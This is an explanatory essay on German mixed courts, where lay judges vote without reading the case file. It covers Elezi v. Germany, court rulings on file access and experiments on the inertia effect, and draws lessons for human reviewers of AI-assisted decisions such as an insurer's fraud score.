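# Lay judges without the case file: what German mixed courts suggest for people who review AI-assisted decisions

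## How a German mixed court decides, and what a reviewer of AI does

In a mixed court, professional judges and citizens without legal training hear a case, deliberate and vote together. Germany tries crimes of medium gravity and nearly all serious crimes this way. The citizens, called lay judges (*Schöffen*), serve for a term of years. Unlike jurors, who deliberate without the judge and usually decide only on guilt, lay judges also vote on the sentence and on points of law. Mixed courts are more common than juries in Europe. In *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*, Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans (2023) found mixed courts in the criminal justice systems of 18 EU member states and juries in five.

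In a German criminal trial, the presiding judge has read the case file, the written record of the investigation that police and prosecution compile beforehand. The lay judges normally have not read it, so they vote on a case that a better-informed colleague has prepared.

Something similar happens in offices when people review AI-assisted decisions. An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person for which a computer system supplies a score, a classification or a recommendation. A reviewer often has to approve, change or reject it, before or after it takes effect, and often cannot inspect what it is based on. Germany has trusted lay judges with full votes since the nineteenth century. Whether that should encourage people who design such reviews depends on what the lay judge and the reviewer each lack.

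### Who sits on the bench

The number of lay judges on a German criminal bench is always two. The number of professionals varies with the court and the case.

| Court | Professional judges | Lay judges | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local court | 1 | 2 | Expected sentence of two to four years |
| Local court, extended bench | 2 | 2 | The same, where the case is unusually large |
| Regional court, grand criminal division | 2 or 3 | 2 | Expected sentence above four years; always three professionals for murder and manslaughter |
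| Regional court, small criminal division | 1 (2 after an extended bench) | 2 | Appeals from the local court |

A professional judge sits alone in cases below the two-year threshold, and most defendants never meet a lay judge. According to *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System*, by the legal scholar Rönnau, lay judges took part in 137,615 of the 730,956 criminal proceedings that German courts concluded in 2014, a little under a fifth.

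The Courts Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection publishes in English, sets out who may serve as a lay judge. Lay judges must be German citizens and should be between 25 and 69 when their term begins. Judges, prosecutors, attorneys and police officers should not serve. Every five years, each municipality draws up a list of candidates that should reflect the population by sex, age, occupation and social status, and a committee at the local court selects lay judges from it for a five-year term. A judge then draws lots in public to decide who sits on which days of the coming year, so nobody can pick lay judges to suit a particular defendant. The courts aim to give each lay judge no more than twelve sitting days a year.

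According to Schecker's master's thesis, 38,410 lay judges took office at the start of 2019. Not all of them had volunteered. *Für einen resilienten Rechtsstaat*, a parliamentary motion by the party Die Linke (Valent, Ramelow and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate by the lay judges' federation that municipalities had to draft about 20 per cent of the candidates in 2018. In *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, the sociologist of law Machura (2016) describes lay judges as mostly middle-class, well educated and in their fifties and sixties, so they are not quite the cross-section of society that the law calls for. They do gain more experience than jurors, who serve for one case. A lay judge often hears more than one case in a day, and after a year or two may know the professional judge's habits.

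### One case from file to judgment

In an invented but ordinary case, a man is charged with breaking into a flat and taking jewellery. A neighbour says she saw him on the stairs, and the police found a shoe print by the door. He has earlier convictions. The prosecution expects a sentence of about two and a half years, so it brings the case before a local court of one professional judge and two lay judges.

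By now there is a file containing the neighbour's statement from the night of the burglary, the officers' notes, a laboratory report on the print and the man's criminal record. A professional judge reads all of it and decides whether the evidence is good enough for a trial. The lay judges have no part in this, because under section 30 of the Act the professional alone makes the necessary decisions outside the main hearing. According to Machura, the judge who prepares the trial forms one or more rival theories of the case from the file and then tests them in open court. By this point the police, prosecutor and judge have each had the chance to drop the case, and the cases that remain usually look likely to end in conviction.

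The two lay judges arrive on the morning of the trial knowing nothing about the defendant, though they have known the date for months. The presiding judge gives them a short introduction in chambers, and its quality varies. Machura found reports that some judges gave a neutral outline, some said a few unhelpful words, some explained nothing, and some tried to influence the lay judges before the hearing began. If the professionals have already made a deal with the defence, the presiding judge must tell the lay judges at this point, and they are free to reject it.

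When the hearing begins, the prosecutor presents the charge, and the presiding judge, who in Germany does most of the questioning, examines the defendant, the neighbour, the officer and the expert on shoe prints. The lay judges may ask questions too, but seldom do, and the presiding judge can reject questions that are improper or irrelevant. Machura gives several reasons for their silence, including the authoritarian style of some presiding judges and the difficulty of knowing what to ask without having seen the file. He adds that lay judges generally work out in the end what the trial is about. They may not investigate on their own. The Amtsgericht Hann. Münden's *Merkblatt fuer Schoeffen*, a local court's leaflet for its lay judges, rules out private interviews with witnesses and visits to the scene.

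Under the immediacy rule in section 261 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure, the three judges may base their judgment only on evidence presented at the hearing, not on the file.

Suppose the neighbour told the police on the night of the burglary that the man on the stairs wore a red jacket. In court she does not mention it and nobody asks. The presiding judge knows about the jacket, but the lay judges do not. The court may not count the jacket for or against the defendant unless it comes up in the courtroom. If the presiding judge thinks it matters, he has to ask the neighbour about it there, so that the lay judges and everyone else in the room hear about it, including the defendant, who can answer.

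A lay judge without the file still sees and hears all the evidence on which the judgment may rest. She doesn't get to preview it, though, and this is a real disadvantage. The professional knows what the hearing has left out, and because he runs the hearing, he has a lot of influence over which parts of the file reach her. He also cannot forget the page about the jacket. German lawyers have long disputed whether lay judges should therefore see the file too. Still, the law does not allow evidence that only the professional has seen to count towards the verdict. This is the most important point for the comparison with AI.

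After the closing speeches, the three judges withdraw to deliberate. Section 30 makes each lay judge a full judge whose vote counts as much as the professional's, during the hearing as well as in the deliberation. The presiding judge leads the discussion and collects the votes. Lay judges vote before professionals, the younger lay judge before the older, and the presiding judge votes last. This order is meant to keep his opinion from influencing the lay judges. In a court with a single professional judge, it protects them less than it seems to. Rönnau explains that this judge opens by proposing a decision, so the lay judges hear the view of the best-informed person in the room before they vote.

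The judges often take no formal vote. Machura describes a culture of consensus in which they talk until everyone seems to share one view, and many leave feeling that the result is roughly what they had in mind anyway. This makes it hard to trace how lay and professional judges influence each other.

When they do vote, section 263 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires two-thirds of the votes for any decision against the defendant on guilt or on the legal consequences of the offence, according to the English text on the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence* page. In our court of three, that means two votes. The blocking vote, the smallest number of members who can together prevent a decision against the defendant, is also two. The two lay judges can therefore jointly acquit or convict the man over the professional judge's objection.

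The professional judge, who presides, announces the judgment and writes the reasons. The lay judges neither draft nor sign them. All three must keep the deliberation secret or face criminal punishment, and a reader of the judgment cannot tell whether it was unanimous. If the lay judges have outvoted the professional, he has to justify in writing a result he opposed. Machura mentions a trick in which the judge deliberately makes obvious mistakes in the written reasons so that a higher court will overturn the decision. He notes that this would be harder if lay judges routinely signed the reasons.

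### A reviewer at an insurance company

The next example, also invented, is an everyday AI-assisted decision. A woman comes home to a broken lock and claims 2,400 euros from her household insurer for a laptop and a bicycle. The insurer's computer system compares her claim with past claims, gives it a fraud score of 81 out of 100 and recommends refusal. Before the insurer sends its decision, a clerk has to approve, change or reject the recommendation. The clerk is the reviewer. The woman is the affected person, whose position corresponds to the defendant's in court. The clerk's screen shows her name, the amount claimed, the score and the recommendation.

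People often describe a clerk in this position as facing a "black box". The phrase runs together three separate things that he may lack.

The clerk may not have the input data, the facts about this woman that went into the score. Perhaps the system drew on a commercial address database that wrongly lists a previous tenant's false claim under her name. Anyone who saw the entry would spot the mistake in a minute, but the clerk can't if he sees only the number 81.

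He may also not know the system's workings, meaning how it gets from those facts to the score. Even if he has every input and all of it is correct, he may not know that the system treats any claim in the first month of a policy as close to proof of fraud. The company that sold the system may keep its workings secret, or nobody may be able to state them briefly, because the score is calculated from a very large number of numerical weights set in training.

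He may also lack the knowledge to judge either. Even with the data and a full technical description, he may not know how often honest customers claim in the first month. He may not know whether a score of 81 means that 81 in 100 such claims turned out to be fraudulent, or only that this claim looks more suspicious than 81 per cent of the others. A clerk who cannot tell these two meanings apart gains little from the extra documents.

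A reviewer would need the records to find the mistaken address, and a good account of the system to find the crude rule about new policies. A clerk who cannot interpret a score would also need training or an adviser to make much use of either.

By comparison, the lay judge in the burglary trial has the input data in the sense that matters in law, since she heard the neighbour herself. The professional judge's reasoning corresponds to the system's workings. She cannot observe it directly, but she can ask him why he believes the neighbour and weigh his answer against her own impression. She lacks legal knowledge, but the professional is there to supply it, and much of the case does not depend on it. Machura cites an experienced judge who held that lay judges are no worse than professionals at understanding what happened, and fall behind only when the court has to apply the letter of the law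 to the facts.

The clerk who sees only a score is much worse off. He is like a lay judge who missed the hearing and knows only that the presiding judge is fairly sure the defendant is guilty. German law does not let such a judge decide a case. In long trials, the presiding judge can have additional lay judges attend the hearing, so that if a lay judge falls ill, the replacement will have heard the evidence too.

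Not every reviewer works like this. A clerk who can open the woman's records, telephone her and ask for the police report has more freedom than a lay judge, who is not allowed to investigate. Job titles and phrases such as "human review" do not show which kind of reviewer a company or authority employs.

Even a lay judge who hears all the evidence may defer to her better-informed colleague, adopting that colleague's view instead of forming her own. A clerk can defer to a score in the same way. For clerks, a rough measure of this is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the system's recommendation. But a low rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that the clerk is inattentive, just as the lay judges on a unanimous bench may have agreed or merely deferred.

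Can lay judges who have not read the case file really oversee a decision prepared by someone who has? If they can, would the same arrangement work for a reviewer who relies on a computer system with more information than they have, and who may never have heard the evidence?

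## Elezi v. Germany: why lay judges are kept from the case file

In February 2001 the lay judges in a Berlin smuggling trial read several hundred pages of the prosecution's account of the case, which German lay judges are normally not allowed to see. The defendant, Ruzhdi Elezi, objected. He lost in every German court, then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had not had an impartial tribunal. The court's judgment, *Elezi v. Germany* (2008), sets out the German reasons for keeping lay judges from the file and how far German judges had come to doubt them.

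### The confession and the 641 pages

Police arrested Elezi, a Serbian national living in Berlin, in August 1999 on suspicion of helping to smuggle Yugoslav citizens into Germany. The following May, prosecutors charged him, his sister and four other people in an indictment of 641 pages. The first 81 pages contained the charges, including what each defendant had allegedly done, when and where, and which law it broke. Pages 253 to 636 contained what German lawyers call the essential results of the investigation. There the prosecutors described each offence in detail and summarised the witness statements and intercepted telephone calls that were to prove it. They also gave their opinion that Elezi had signed a sham employment contract with his sister to appear to have a legal income, and that he deserved a heavier sentence for involving his young children.

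Lay judges hear only the charges, which the prosecutor reads aloud. The essential results go to the professional judges and the defence.

Elezi's trial opened in October 2000 before three professional and two lay judges, with two more lay judges attending as substitutes. In December, after his sister had confessed, the court separated her case from his to finish it sooner, but the same judges continued to hear both. She said that she had committed the offences described in the essential results, in the manner described there, and refused to add anything. Anyone who had not read those pages could not know what she had confessed to, so the professional judges gave all four lay judges a copy to read outside the hearing. It covered all six defendants, including Elezi, whose own trial was still going on.

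Three days later, on the fifteenth day of his hearing, the court told Elezi. He challenged the four lay judges for bias, arguing that they could no longer follow the trial with an open mind after reading the prosecution's whole assessment of the evidence. The lay judges replied in four identically worded declarations. They wrote that the presiding judge had explained, before they read the pages, that the text gave the prosecution's view, that lay judges do not normally see it, and that they had to keep the two cases separate. They said they had understood this and were not biased. Elezi alleged that the presiding judge had drafted the declarations for them. The professional judges rejected the challenge, and then a second one that he brought against them.

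After forty-two hearings, the court acquitted Elezi of planning a robbery, convicted him of smuggling people as a member of a gang and sentenced him to four and a half years. It relied on evidence from the hearing. Elezi had admitted storing and handing over passports. A police officer reported on the intercepted calls, a man the gang had smuggled in testified that he had picked up his passport at Elezi's café, and police had found 450 Yugoslav passports in Elezi's home. On appeal, Elezi pointed out that the professional judges had named the wrong person as the defendant in their written judgment. He argued that if trained judges could confuse the two cases, lay judges certainly could. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed his appeal without giving further reasons, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to consider his complaint.

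### What Strasbourg decided and what it left open

The seven judges in Strasbourg unanimously found no violation. Elezi had not claimed that the lay judges bore him personal ill will, so the Court asked only whether he had objectively good grounds to fear that they were partial.

The European Court of Human Rights first considered how the lay judges had received the pages. German statute law does not regulate whether lay judges may see the file. The Berlin judges gave them the pages to establish what the sister had confessed to, not to pass on the prosecution's opinion of the evidence. Normally someone would have read the pages out in court. The lay judges were also the only participants who did not yet have a full copy.

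The Court then considered whether the lay judges had made up their minds too early. Under its earlier case law, a judge who knows the file in detail is not partial for that reason alone. The Court found sufficient safeguards in the presiding judge's warning and the more than twenty hearings that followed, on which the lay judges could base their final view. It added that Elezi had never objected to being tried by the same bench that had convicted his sister, an accomplice.

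The evidence for the first safeguard is weak. The Court knew what the lay judges had understood only through a declaration they signed after Elezi had accused them of bias. Few people in that position would write that the prosecution had persuaded them. The later hearings count for more, since the lay judges heard much of the evidence after reading the pages. But someone who already knows one side's story may listen to each witness for confirmation. The Court did not have to find out whether this had happened, because its test concerned the grounds for Elezi's fear, not the effect of the reading.

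In paragraph 53 the Court expressly left open whether lay judges should be on an equal footing with professional judges. Nobody doubts the impartiality of professional judges because they have read the whole indictment. In his German headnotes to the judgment, published as EGMR's *Elezi vs. Deutschland* (2008), the editor Karsten Gaede ties the result closely to the facts. He writes that showing lay judges the prosecution's account does not always justify doubts about their impartiality, at least where the court did so in another defendant's case to explain that defendant's confession.

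### Where the German rule comes from

The rule that Elezi relied on goes back to the Reich Supreme Court, Germany's highest criminal court until 1945. It held that lay judges who read the prosecution's account might confuse their impressions of it with those of the hearing, while professional judges could generally keep the two apart because of their training and experience. Giving lay judges the account therefore violated the immediacy rule and the related principle that a criminal court bases its decision on what people say aloud in the courtroom.

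After the war the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) adopted this view and applied it strictly. In 1958 it overturned a judgment because a lay judge had read parts of the indictment during the trial while turning the pages for the one-armed professional judge sitting next to him.

Two years later the First Senate, a division of the BGH, questioned this rule. It remarked that the law did not provide for treating lay and professional judges differently, and that nobody could give a convincing reason for doing so. It added that people entrusted by law with deciding every difficult question in a trial could surely understand an indictment. These remarks did not change the rule, because the Senate's decision did not depend on them.

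The question came up again in a drug trial in Wuppertal. The court played long recordings of foreign-language telephone calls, which an interpreter translated. At the end of the day's hearing, the lay judges said they had not been able to follow who was speaking, which people and places the speakers meant, or which words might be code for drugs. The presiding judge gave them 71 pages of transcripts from the file so they could go over the calls they had heard and read along with the rest. The transcripts contained explanatory notes and had important passages in bold, and the professional judges had added their own underlinings, deletions and comments. After the defence objected, the court introduced these additions as evidence too.

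The BGH (1997) upheld the convictions. It reasoned that transcripts that help a lay judge follow evidence in the hearing are very different from a text in which prosecutors weigh the suspicion against a defendant. It said it was inclined to drop the ban on showing lay judges the prosecution's account too, but did not need to decide this. Eleven years later Strasbourg also avoided deciding, so the highest courts involved have expressed considerable doubt about the rule without formally abandoning it.

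The ban also appears in the *RiStBV*, the guidelines for criminal proceedings agreed on by Germany's justice ministers. Under guideline 126(3), lay judges may not have access to the indictment. In long or difficult cases, they may have a copy of the charges during the hearing, once the prosecutor has read them out. Under guideline 126(2), professional judges should conduct the hearing so that lay judges can follow it, and should explain formalities and technical terms. The guidelines are not statute, and in Strasbourg the German government defended the Berlin judges by arguing that guideline 126(3) was only a recommendation that did not bind the courts. It also argued that lay judges should have the same information as professional judges because their votes count equally.

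### What lay judges may read

German law requires lay judges to read documents in some trials. Under the self-reading procedure in section 249 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a court can skip reading documents aloud if all its members, lay and professional, read them and everyone else involved has the chance to do so. Parliament introduced the procedure in 1979 and extended it in 1987, which the BGH took as a further sign that lay judges can cope with documents.

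A trial that reached the BGH in 2024 shows how this works. According to the facts reproduced in the legal database Omnilex (2024), the presiding judge ordered self-reading for a list of documents on the third day. The lay judges, the prosecutor, the defendant and his lawyer all received copies. On the fifth day, the presiding judge stated for the record that the judges and lay judges had read the documents and that the others had had the opportunity to read them.

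These documents count as evidence, and the defendant can respond to their contents because he knows exactly which pages the lay judges have read. The essential results of the investigation are one side's argument about the evidence. If a lay judge reads them privately, the defendant cannot tell which passage impressed her.

The same distinction helps with the insurance clerk's case. The woman's police report and earlier claims are like the Wuppertal transcripts, because the clerk can interpret them for himself. The fraud score of 81 is more like the essential results, because another person or a system has already assessed the material. German courts have long worried about showing lay judges such a conclusion, even when they also see the evidence.

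### The arguments over access

The case for access starts from the lay judges' equal vote, which also covers rulings during the hearing. The BGH said that some of these rulings require knowledge of the file, such as whether a witness may refuse to answer or whether a question is admissible. It thought that barring lay judges from any direct look at the file was incompatible with their equal status, and that in complicated trials they might become "mere extras". It accepted the usual counterargument that a professional judge can tell them whatever they need to know, but did not think this was enough. Lay judges who are supposed to check the professional can also hardly do so with only the facts that he selects for them. By 1997 most German legal writers considered access lawful, and some thought it was necessary in individual cases.

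Opponents of access mostly rely on the Reich Supreme Court's fear that lay judges will confuse the file with the hearing. The BGH answered that professional judges can explain the difference, and that the law already expects lay judges to ignore slanted press reports and evidence that turns out to be inadmissible after they have heard it. Elezi reasonably objected to the comparison with the press, because the prosecution's account is a detailed official argument for convicting this particular defendant. The BGH's answer also shows only that the law consistently presumes lay judges can disregard what they have read or heard, not that they are able to. If they can't, the courts should worry more about press reports instead of worrying less about the file.

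The case file may also influence professional judges. Machura describes a school of German legal thought that would keep the file from all the judges, and mentions experiments in which professionals tended to follow the prosecution's opinion. Denying the file to everyone would be consistent, but it would be hard to combine with a German trial because the presiding judge has to prepare the questioning. Machura also cites a proposal for better-balanced files, which could include statements by the defence, or a note by the judge who prepared the case on what still has to be proved at the hearing.

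The ban has a better justification than the one the courts have used. A judge who remembers the red jacket from the burglary file may not notice that nobody has mentioned it in court. The lay judges have only the hearing to go on, so if they do not find the case proved, perhaps the hearing has not proved it. On this view, their ignorance is useful even if they are as good as professionals at separating what they read in the file from what they heard in court. But it is useful only if they speak up when something is missing, as the lay judges in Wuppertal did. It can also do harm, because a lay judge who has never heard of the jacket cannot ask about it, even if it would clear the defendant.

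The German Lay Judge Association takes a middle position. According to Machura, it asks for a right to see some key parts of the file that are unlikely to prejudice the reader. Machura himself supports access to the necessary parts, together with more systematic training. Presumably a laboratory report or a transcript would qualify and the prosecution's account would not. This position fits the line the BGH drew in 1997 and seems the most defensible one. Someone must still choose the parts, however. If the presiding judge does so alone, the lay judges still depend on his selection, and the Wuppertal transcripts, with the professional judges' underlinings, show how easily he can steer a reader even without meaning to. The self-reading procedure suggests a remedy: give the defence the same pages and a chance to object. In administrative courts and several other branches, lay judges may already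 read the whole file.

### When a confession replaces the hearing

In a negotiated judgment, lay judges may not get the full hearing that otherwise makes up for the missing file. The defendant agrees to confess, and in return the court offers a sentence within an agreed range. Witnesses whom the court would otherwise have questioned for days may never appear. The judges must still satisfy themselves that the confession is true, and the obvious way is to compare it with the file, which the professional judge can do. A lay judge without the file is left to decide whether the confession sounds plausible, which is a weak check when the defendant may have confessed because the offer was good.

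The confession by Elezi's sister is an extreme example of the difficulty, whether or not anyone had bargained with her. It consisted of a reference to a document that lay judges were not supposed to read. If the professional judges had followed guideline 126(3) and not had the pages read aloud, the lay judges would have voted on a confession without knowing what it said.

The lay judges' right to reject a deal is hard to use. The professional judge, the prosecutor and the defence have often agreed before the lay judges hear of it, and all of them want to finish. A lay judge who refuses is asking for a long trial without having seen the evidence. Machura reports considerable criticism that professionals can push their lay colleagues into accepting a deal. In a 2014 survey he cites, a third of prosecutors and professional criminal judges were critical of deals. That year the BGH began systematically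 overturning judgments based on them. Machura expected this to make trial judges more careful, and thought lay judges might gain influence as the courts decided more in the trial itself.

German lay judges are most like the insurance clerk when a case is negotiated. They receive a finished proposal from people who know more than they do, they have little evidence of their own, and rejecting it makes extra work for everyone.

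### The position at the end of 2026

Neither Parliament nor the courts have given lay judges in criminal cases a general right to see the file, and guideline 126(3) still denies them access to the indictment. A large reform of criminal procedure is being prepared, but this question has not been prominent in it. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig appointed an expert commission in September 2025. A list of possible topics for its working groups, available from the legal news site LTO, included negotiated judgments, the immediacy rule, the use of artificial intelligence and the role of lay judges in trials for economic crime. On 16 November 2026 the commission delivered a report of more than 500 pages with over 90 recommendations. In its announcement (reprinted in Burhoff (2026), *Abschlussbericht der Expertenkommission*), the ministry stressed faster proceedings and did not mention lay judges.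 Among the bodies represented on the commission, it named associations of judges and lawyers but none of lay judges. The ministry still has to draft a bill.

One proposal could help lay judges anyway. According to beck-aktuell's *Reformkonzept für die StPO* (2026), the commission recommends a five-year pilot in which selected regional and higher regional courts audio-record hearings and transcribe them automatically. A transcript contains only what the judges have already heard, so the old objection to the file does not apply. If courts let lay judges use the transcripts, a lay judge on the thirtieth day of a trial could look up what a witness said on the third. However, the pilot would not cover local courts.

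Another proposal would let courts read out records of earlier interviews more often, including interviews with the defendant. The lawyers' association RAV objects to this in its *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht* (2026) because it fears that trials would rely more on the file and less on the oral hearing. Lay judges would learn more of what the file contains, and the defence would know that they had. But lay judges would have fewer chances to watch witnesses answer questions, which is the part of their job that doesn't require the file. A separate plan of Hubig's, described in beck-aktuell's *Reform des Schöffenrechts* (2026), would tighten the requirements for becoming a lay judge in order to keep extremists out, but it doesn't address access to the file.

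A 2017 law made electronic criminal files compulsory from 1 January 2026, according to the justice ministry's draft law, BMJV's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Vorschriften*. The resulting government bill, printed by the Bundestag, proposed letting the federal and state governments allow paper files for one more year. Electronic filing does not entitle lay judges to read the file, but it weakens the practical objections, because a court can open selected documents to a lay judge without copying hundreds of pages or letting the only original out of the building. The remaining objection is the Reich Supreme Court's, that lay readers confuse the file with the hearing while trained judges do not. Experiments can test this, because it is a claim about how people judge after reading.

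## Does reading the file first bias a judge? German experiments and Taiwan's citizen judges

The Reich Supreme Court had assumed that trained judges can keep what they read in the file separate from what they hear at the hearing. The criminal law professor Bernd Schünemann and his colleagues at the University of Mannheim tested this assumption in experiments published from 1983 on.

### The Mannheim experiments

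Schünemann started from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike having contradictory beliefs and look for the easiest way to remove the contradiction. A German judge who has read the file has also had to decide that a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. If a witness he expected to incriminate the defendant clears him instead, the judge can conclude that the witness is lying, decide that the other witnesses matter more, or give up his belief that the defendant is guilty. Schünemann expected judges to give up that belief only when the exonerating evidence was exceptionally strong. Otherwise they would overrate evidence that fitted their first hypothesis and underrate evidence that did not, a tendency psychologists call the inertia effect.

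Barton (1993), in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, summarised the experiments for defence lawyers, who wanted to know whether to present their evidence early or save it for a surprise. Schünemann thought his first attempt had failed because the evidence in the invented case was not ambiguous enough. In a later experiment, 45 participants read an investigation file and stated in writing whether they would open a trial. The file was incriminating for one group and balanced for the other. Both groups then read the same record of the hearing, which the researchers had written to leave the verdict open. Those with the incriminating file decided to open the trial more often, convicted more often, and felt surer of their verdicts.

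Everyone in that experiment read some kind of file, so its results support the proposal for better-balanced files, which Machura mentions, at least as well as they support keeping files from judges.

Wolfgang Bandilla, who worked with Schünemann, ran two more experiments. In one, 34 trainee lawyers read a file and then the record of a disputed trial. For some of them, the record ended with a surprise defence witness who accused the prosecution's witnesses of lying and plotting against the defendant. Of these trainees, 80 per cent convicted, against 68 per cent of the others. Barton concluded that a late defence witness can backfire. The verdicts alone are weak support for this, because in a group of 34 those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 13 of 19, a gap that chance could easily produce. But the trainees who read the surprise witness's evidence also rated the main prosecution witnesses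 as significantly more believable, which is hard to explain unless they were defending a view they already held.

The other experiment bears most directly on the German rule. Bandilla had 35 judges and prosecutors work through a long trial record on a computer. One group had received the complete investigation file a few days earlier, and the other had not. Near the end, the defence called a witness who spoke for the defendant. He came as a surprise to those who had read the file, while for the other group he was as new as every other witness. Everyone who had read the file convicted, a statistically significant difference from the other group. The file readers also remembered the defence witness's evidence less well and credited him with statements he had never made.

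Accounts of this experiment often report that 17 of 17 participants convicted with the file and 8 of 18 without it. Barton's summary confirms the total of 35 and says that all the file readers convicted, but it gives no number for the other group. If the counts are right, luck in dividing up the participants is a poor explanation for the difference, because a random division would put all ten people who acquitted in the group without the file less than once in 4,000 attempts.

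The more serious weakness is that all 35 participants judged the same case. Its witnesses were prison inmates, and the man who spoke for the defendant was a doubtful character witness. One such case cannot show how often the file changes verdicts in other kinds of cases, such as a burglary where the evidence is a shoe print.

### Bias, or just more information?

Participants who had read the file knew more than the others, and some of what they knew pointed to guilt. They may have been reasoning well if they took that evidence into account, although the immediacy rule forbids it. We also can't tell which group got the verdict wrong, because the researchers designed the case to have no clear answer. The faulty memories are better evidence for Schünemann's explanation than the convictions are, because having extra information about a defendant doesn't explain why a judge would misremember what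 a witness said in court.

Schünemann also argued that judges align themselves with the prosecutor, a habit German lawyers call *Schulterschluss*, or closing ranks. The prosecutor is a fellow professional who has studied the same file and concluded that the defendant should stand trial. This explanation calls for a different remedy. Keeping the file from a judge may stop him forming an early hypothesis, but he will still hear the prosecutor in court, who can influence him even if he hasn't read the file. Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues (2008), in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?*, describe research on closing speeches in which the length of the sentence depended on what the prosecutor had asked for, even though the defence spoke afterwards.

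Barton expected the inertia effect to matter where the evidence is contradictory and unreliable, and much less where a laboratory result or a document settles the question. He doubted that judges commit as firmly to a view on the sentence as on guilt. He also pointed out that the effect can directly influence only people who have read the file, usually a minority on a larger bench.

Barton notes in a footnote that the file could indirectly bias a judge who has not read it. She may reason that a colleague has read it, found enough suspicion for a trial, and probably had good grounds. A lay judge who thinks like this adopts the first hypothesis without seeing any of the evidence for it. Withholding the file does not prevent this and may even encourage it, because she cannot check what her colleague's opinion is based on.

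A lay judge who has not read the file can also form a first hypothesis in the courtroom, because she hears the accusation before anything else. Barton describes the trial of two young adults who robbed an elderly couple and locked them in a cellar. The robbers had counted on someone rescuing the couple, but nobody came, and the couple suffered for days. At the trial, the presiding judge called the old man to testify straight after the prosecutor had read the charge. The defendants gave their side only days later, and Barton thought that by then the bench had made up its mind, especially the two lay judges, both pensioners. The defendants received sentences of nearly ten years. Barton could not know what the judges had been thinking, and the crime was grave enough to explain a long sentence.

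### Larger samples and smaller effects

Psychologists now regard samples like Bandilla's as too small. In 2022 researchers gave 143 German judges and prosecutors a short account of a violent crime in which the victim's father was suspected. Most of the participants were judges, and many were at the start of their careers. One witness supported the suspicion, and a second had heard the attacker's voice. In half of the accounts the second witness recognised the voice as the father's, and in the rest she said it had sounded much too young to be his. Everything else about her and the circumstances was the same.

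Participants rated how reliable the second witness's statement was, how trustworthy she was, and how good the conditions were when she heard the voice. Only the ratings of the conditions differed, with participants judging them worse when she contradicted the suspicion. This difference accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings. A test of all three ratings together found no significant effect.

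The researchers repeated the exercise with 519 students and found an effect on two ratings out of three. On a nine-point scale, the students rated the witnessing conditions an average of 5.6 when the witness supported the suspicion and 4.9 when she did not. Their rating of the statement's reliability fell by less than a third of a point. Law students did no better than students of other subjects.

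Some of this may not be bias. If there is good reason to think the father did it, a witness who heard a much younger man is somewhat more likely to have misheard, so a sensible person might rate the listening conditions slightly lower. On the other hand, the researchers thought their results probably understated the effect in real courts, where judges have read the file and committed themselves by opening the trial. Their participants had only read a short account.

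The Mannheim experiments tested something closer to a German trial, so the newer ones do not refute them. But the newer results make it harder to believe that the effect is generally as large as in Bandilla's case. They also count against the Reich Supreme Court's view, because they show no sign that legal training protects anyone. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, also reports that judges have a hard time ignoring inadmissible evidence and are not much better than jurors at disregarding information that one side has introduced to sway them.

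This removes the traditional reason for treating the two groups differently. The mixed arrangement makes sense only if a bench benefits when some members have read the file and others have not.

### When the last evidence counts most

If Schünemann is right, what a judge learns first should influence how they interpret everything that follows. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, found the opposite in two online experiments with 221 and 332 people, whose average ages were 22 in one and 25 in the other. Participants played jurors in the trial of an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. They all read the same evidence, one item at a time, and couldn't go back. The researchers varied the order and asked about half of the participants midway which way they were leaning so far.

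The second experiment produced clearer results. Among people who had to state a leaning halfway through, about 60 per cent of those who saw the incriminating evidence first leaned towards guilt, but only about 33 per cent convicted after reading the rest. Of those who saw the exonerating evidence first, 12 per cent leaned towards guilt halfway through and about 58 per cent convicted. In the first experiment, the order changed how likely people thought it was that the employee was guilty, but its direct effect on verdicts was not statistically significant.

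Having to state a leaning did not measurably change the verdicts. This finding also bears on whether reviewers should record their own view before they see an AI's output. People who leaned towards guilt midway later rated guilt as more probable than people who had not, but they may only have found the case against the employee stronger throughout.

Reading the defence last did not make people's verdicts more accurate, either. The researchers had constructed the case so that, on a strict calculation of probabilities, the employee was more than 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty, yet the people who read his side last were the most likely to acquit him.

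Evidence from real judges is weaker. Kuhn and colleagues sent a 20-minute film of an invented hit-and-run trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. The film had six versions, each presenting the prosecution's expert and two defence witnesses in a different order. Only 208 judges replied, and 83 per cent of those who gave a verdict acquitted. The expert's place in the order made no difference. The alibi witness seemed to help the defendant slightly more when he testified early, though this could have been chance. The eyewitness helped significantly more when he testified late. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that judges give the most weight to the last evidence they hear, but the results for only one of the three witnesses support this.

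These experiments are often hard to reconcile. Kuhn and colleagues discuss one suggestion that people who read evidence hold on to their first impression, while people who watch witnesses are swayed by their last. That would suit a judge who reads a file and then sits through a hearing, but Engel and colleagues found that people who only read the evidence gave the most weight to what came last.

Commitment may be a better explanation. The file readers in Bandilla's experiment had several days to settle on a view of the case, and a real German judge has also signed an order opening the trial. The mock jurors spent about 45 minutes on the theft case and knew that their leaning did not bind them. Nobody in these experiments tested that difference directly, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, signing the order biases a judge more than reading the file does, and a judge could safely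 study the file if a colleague had decided whether the case should go to trial.

### What ignorance of the file can protect

There is a reasonable argument that not knowing the file protects a judge from bias when the evidence is contradictory and the judge must decide whom to believe. This argument rests mainly on one experiment with 35 people and one invented trial. The larger experiments found smaller effects, or effects in the other direction, and did not test the reading of a file. A court could not predict from this research how many verdicts would change if it gave its lay judges the file.

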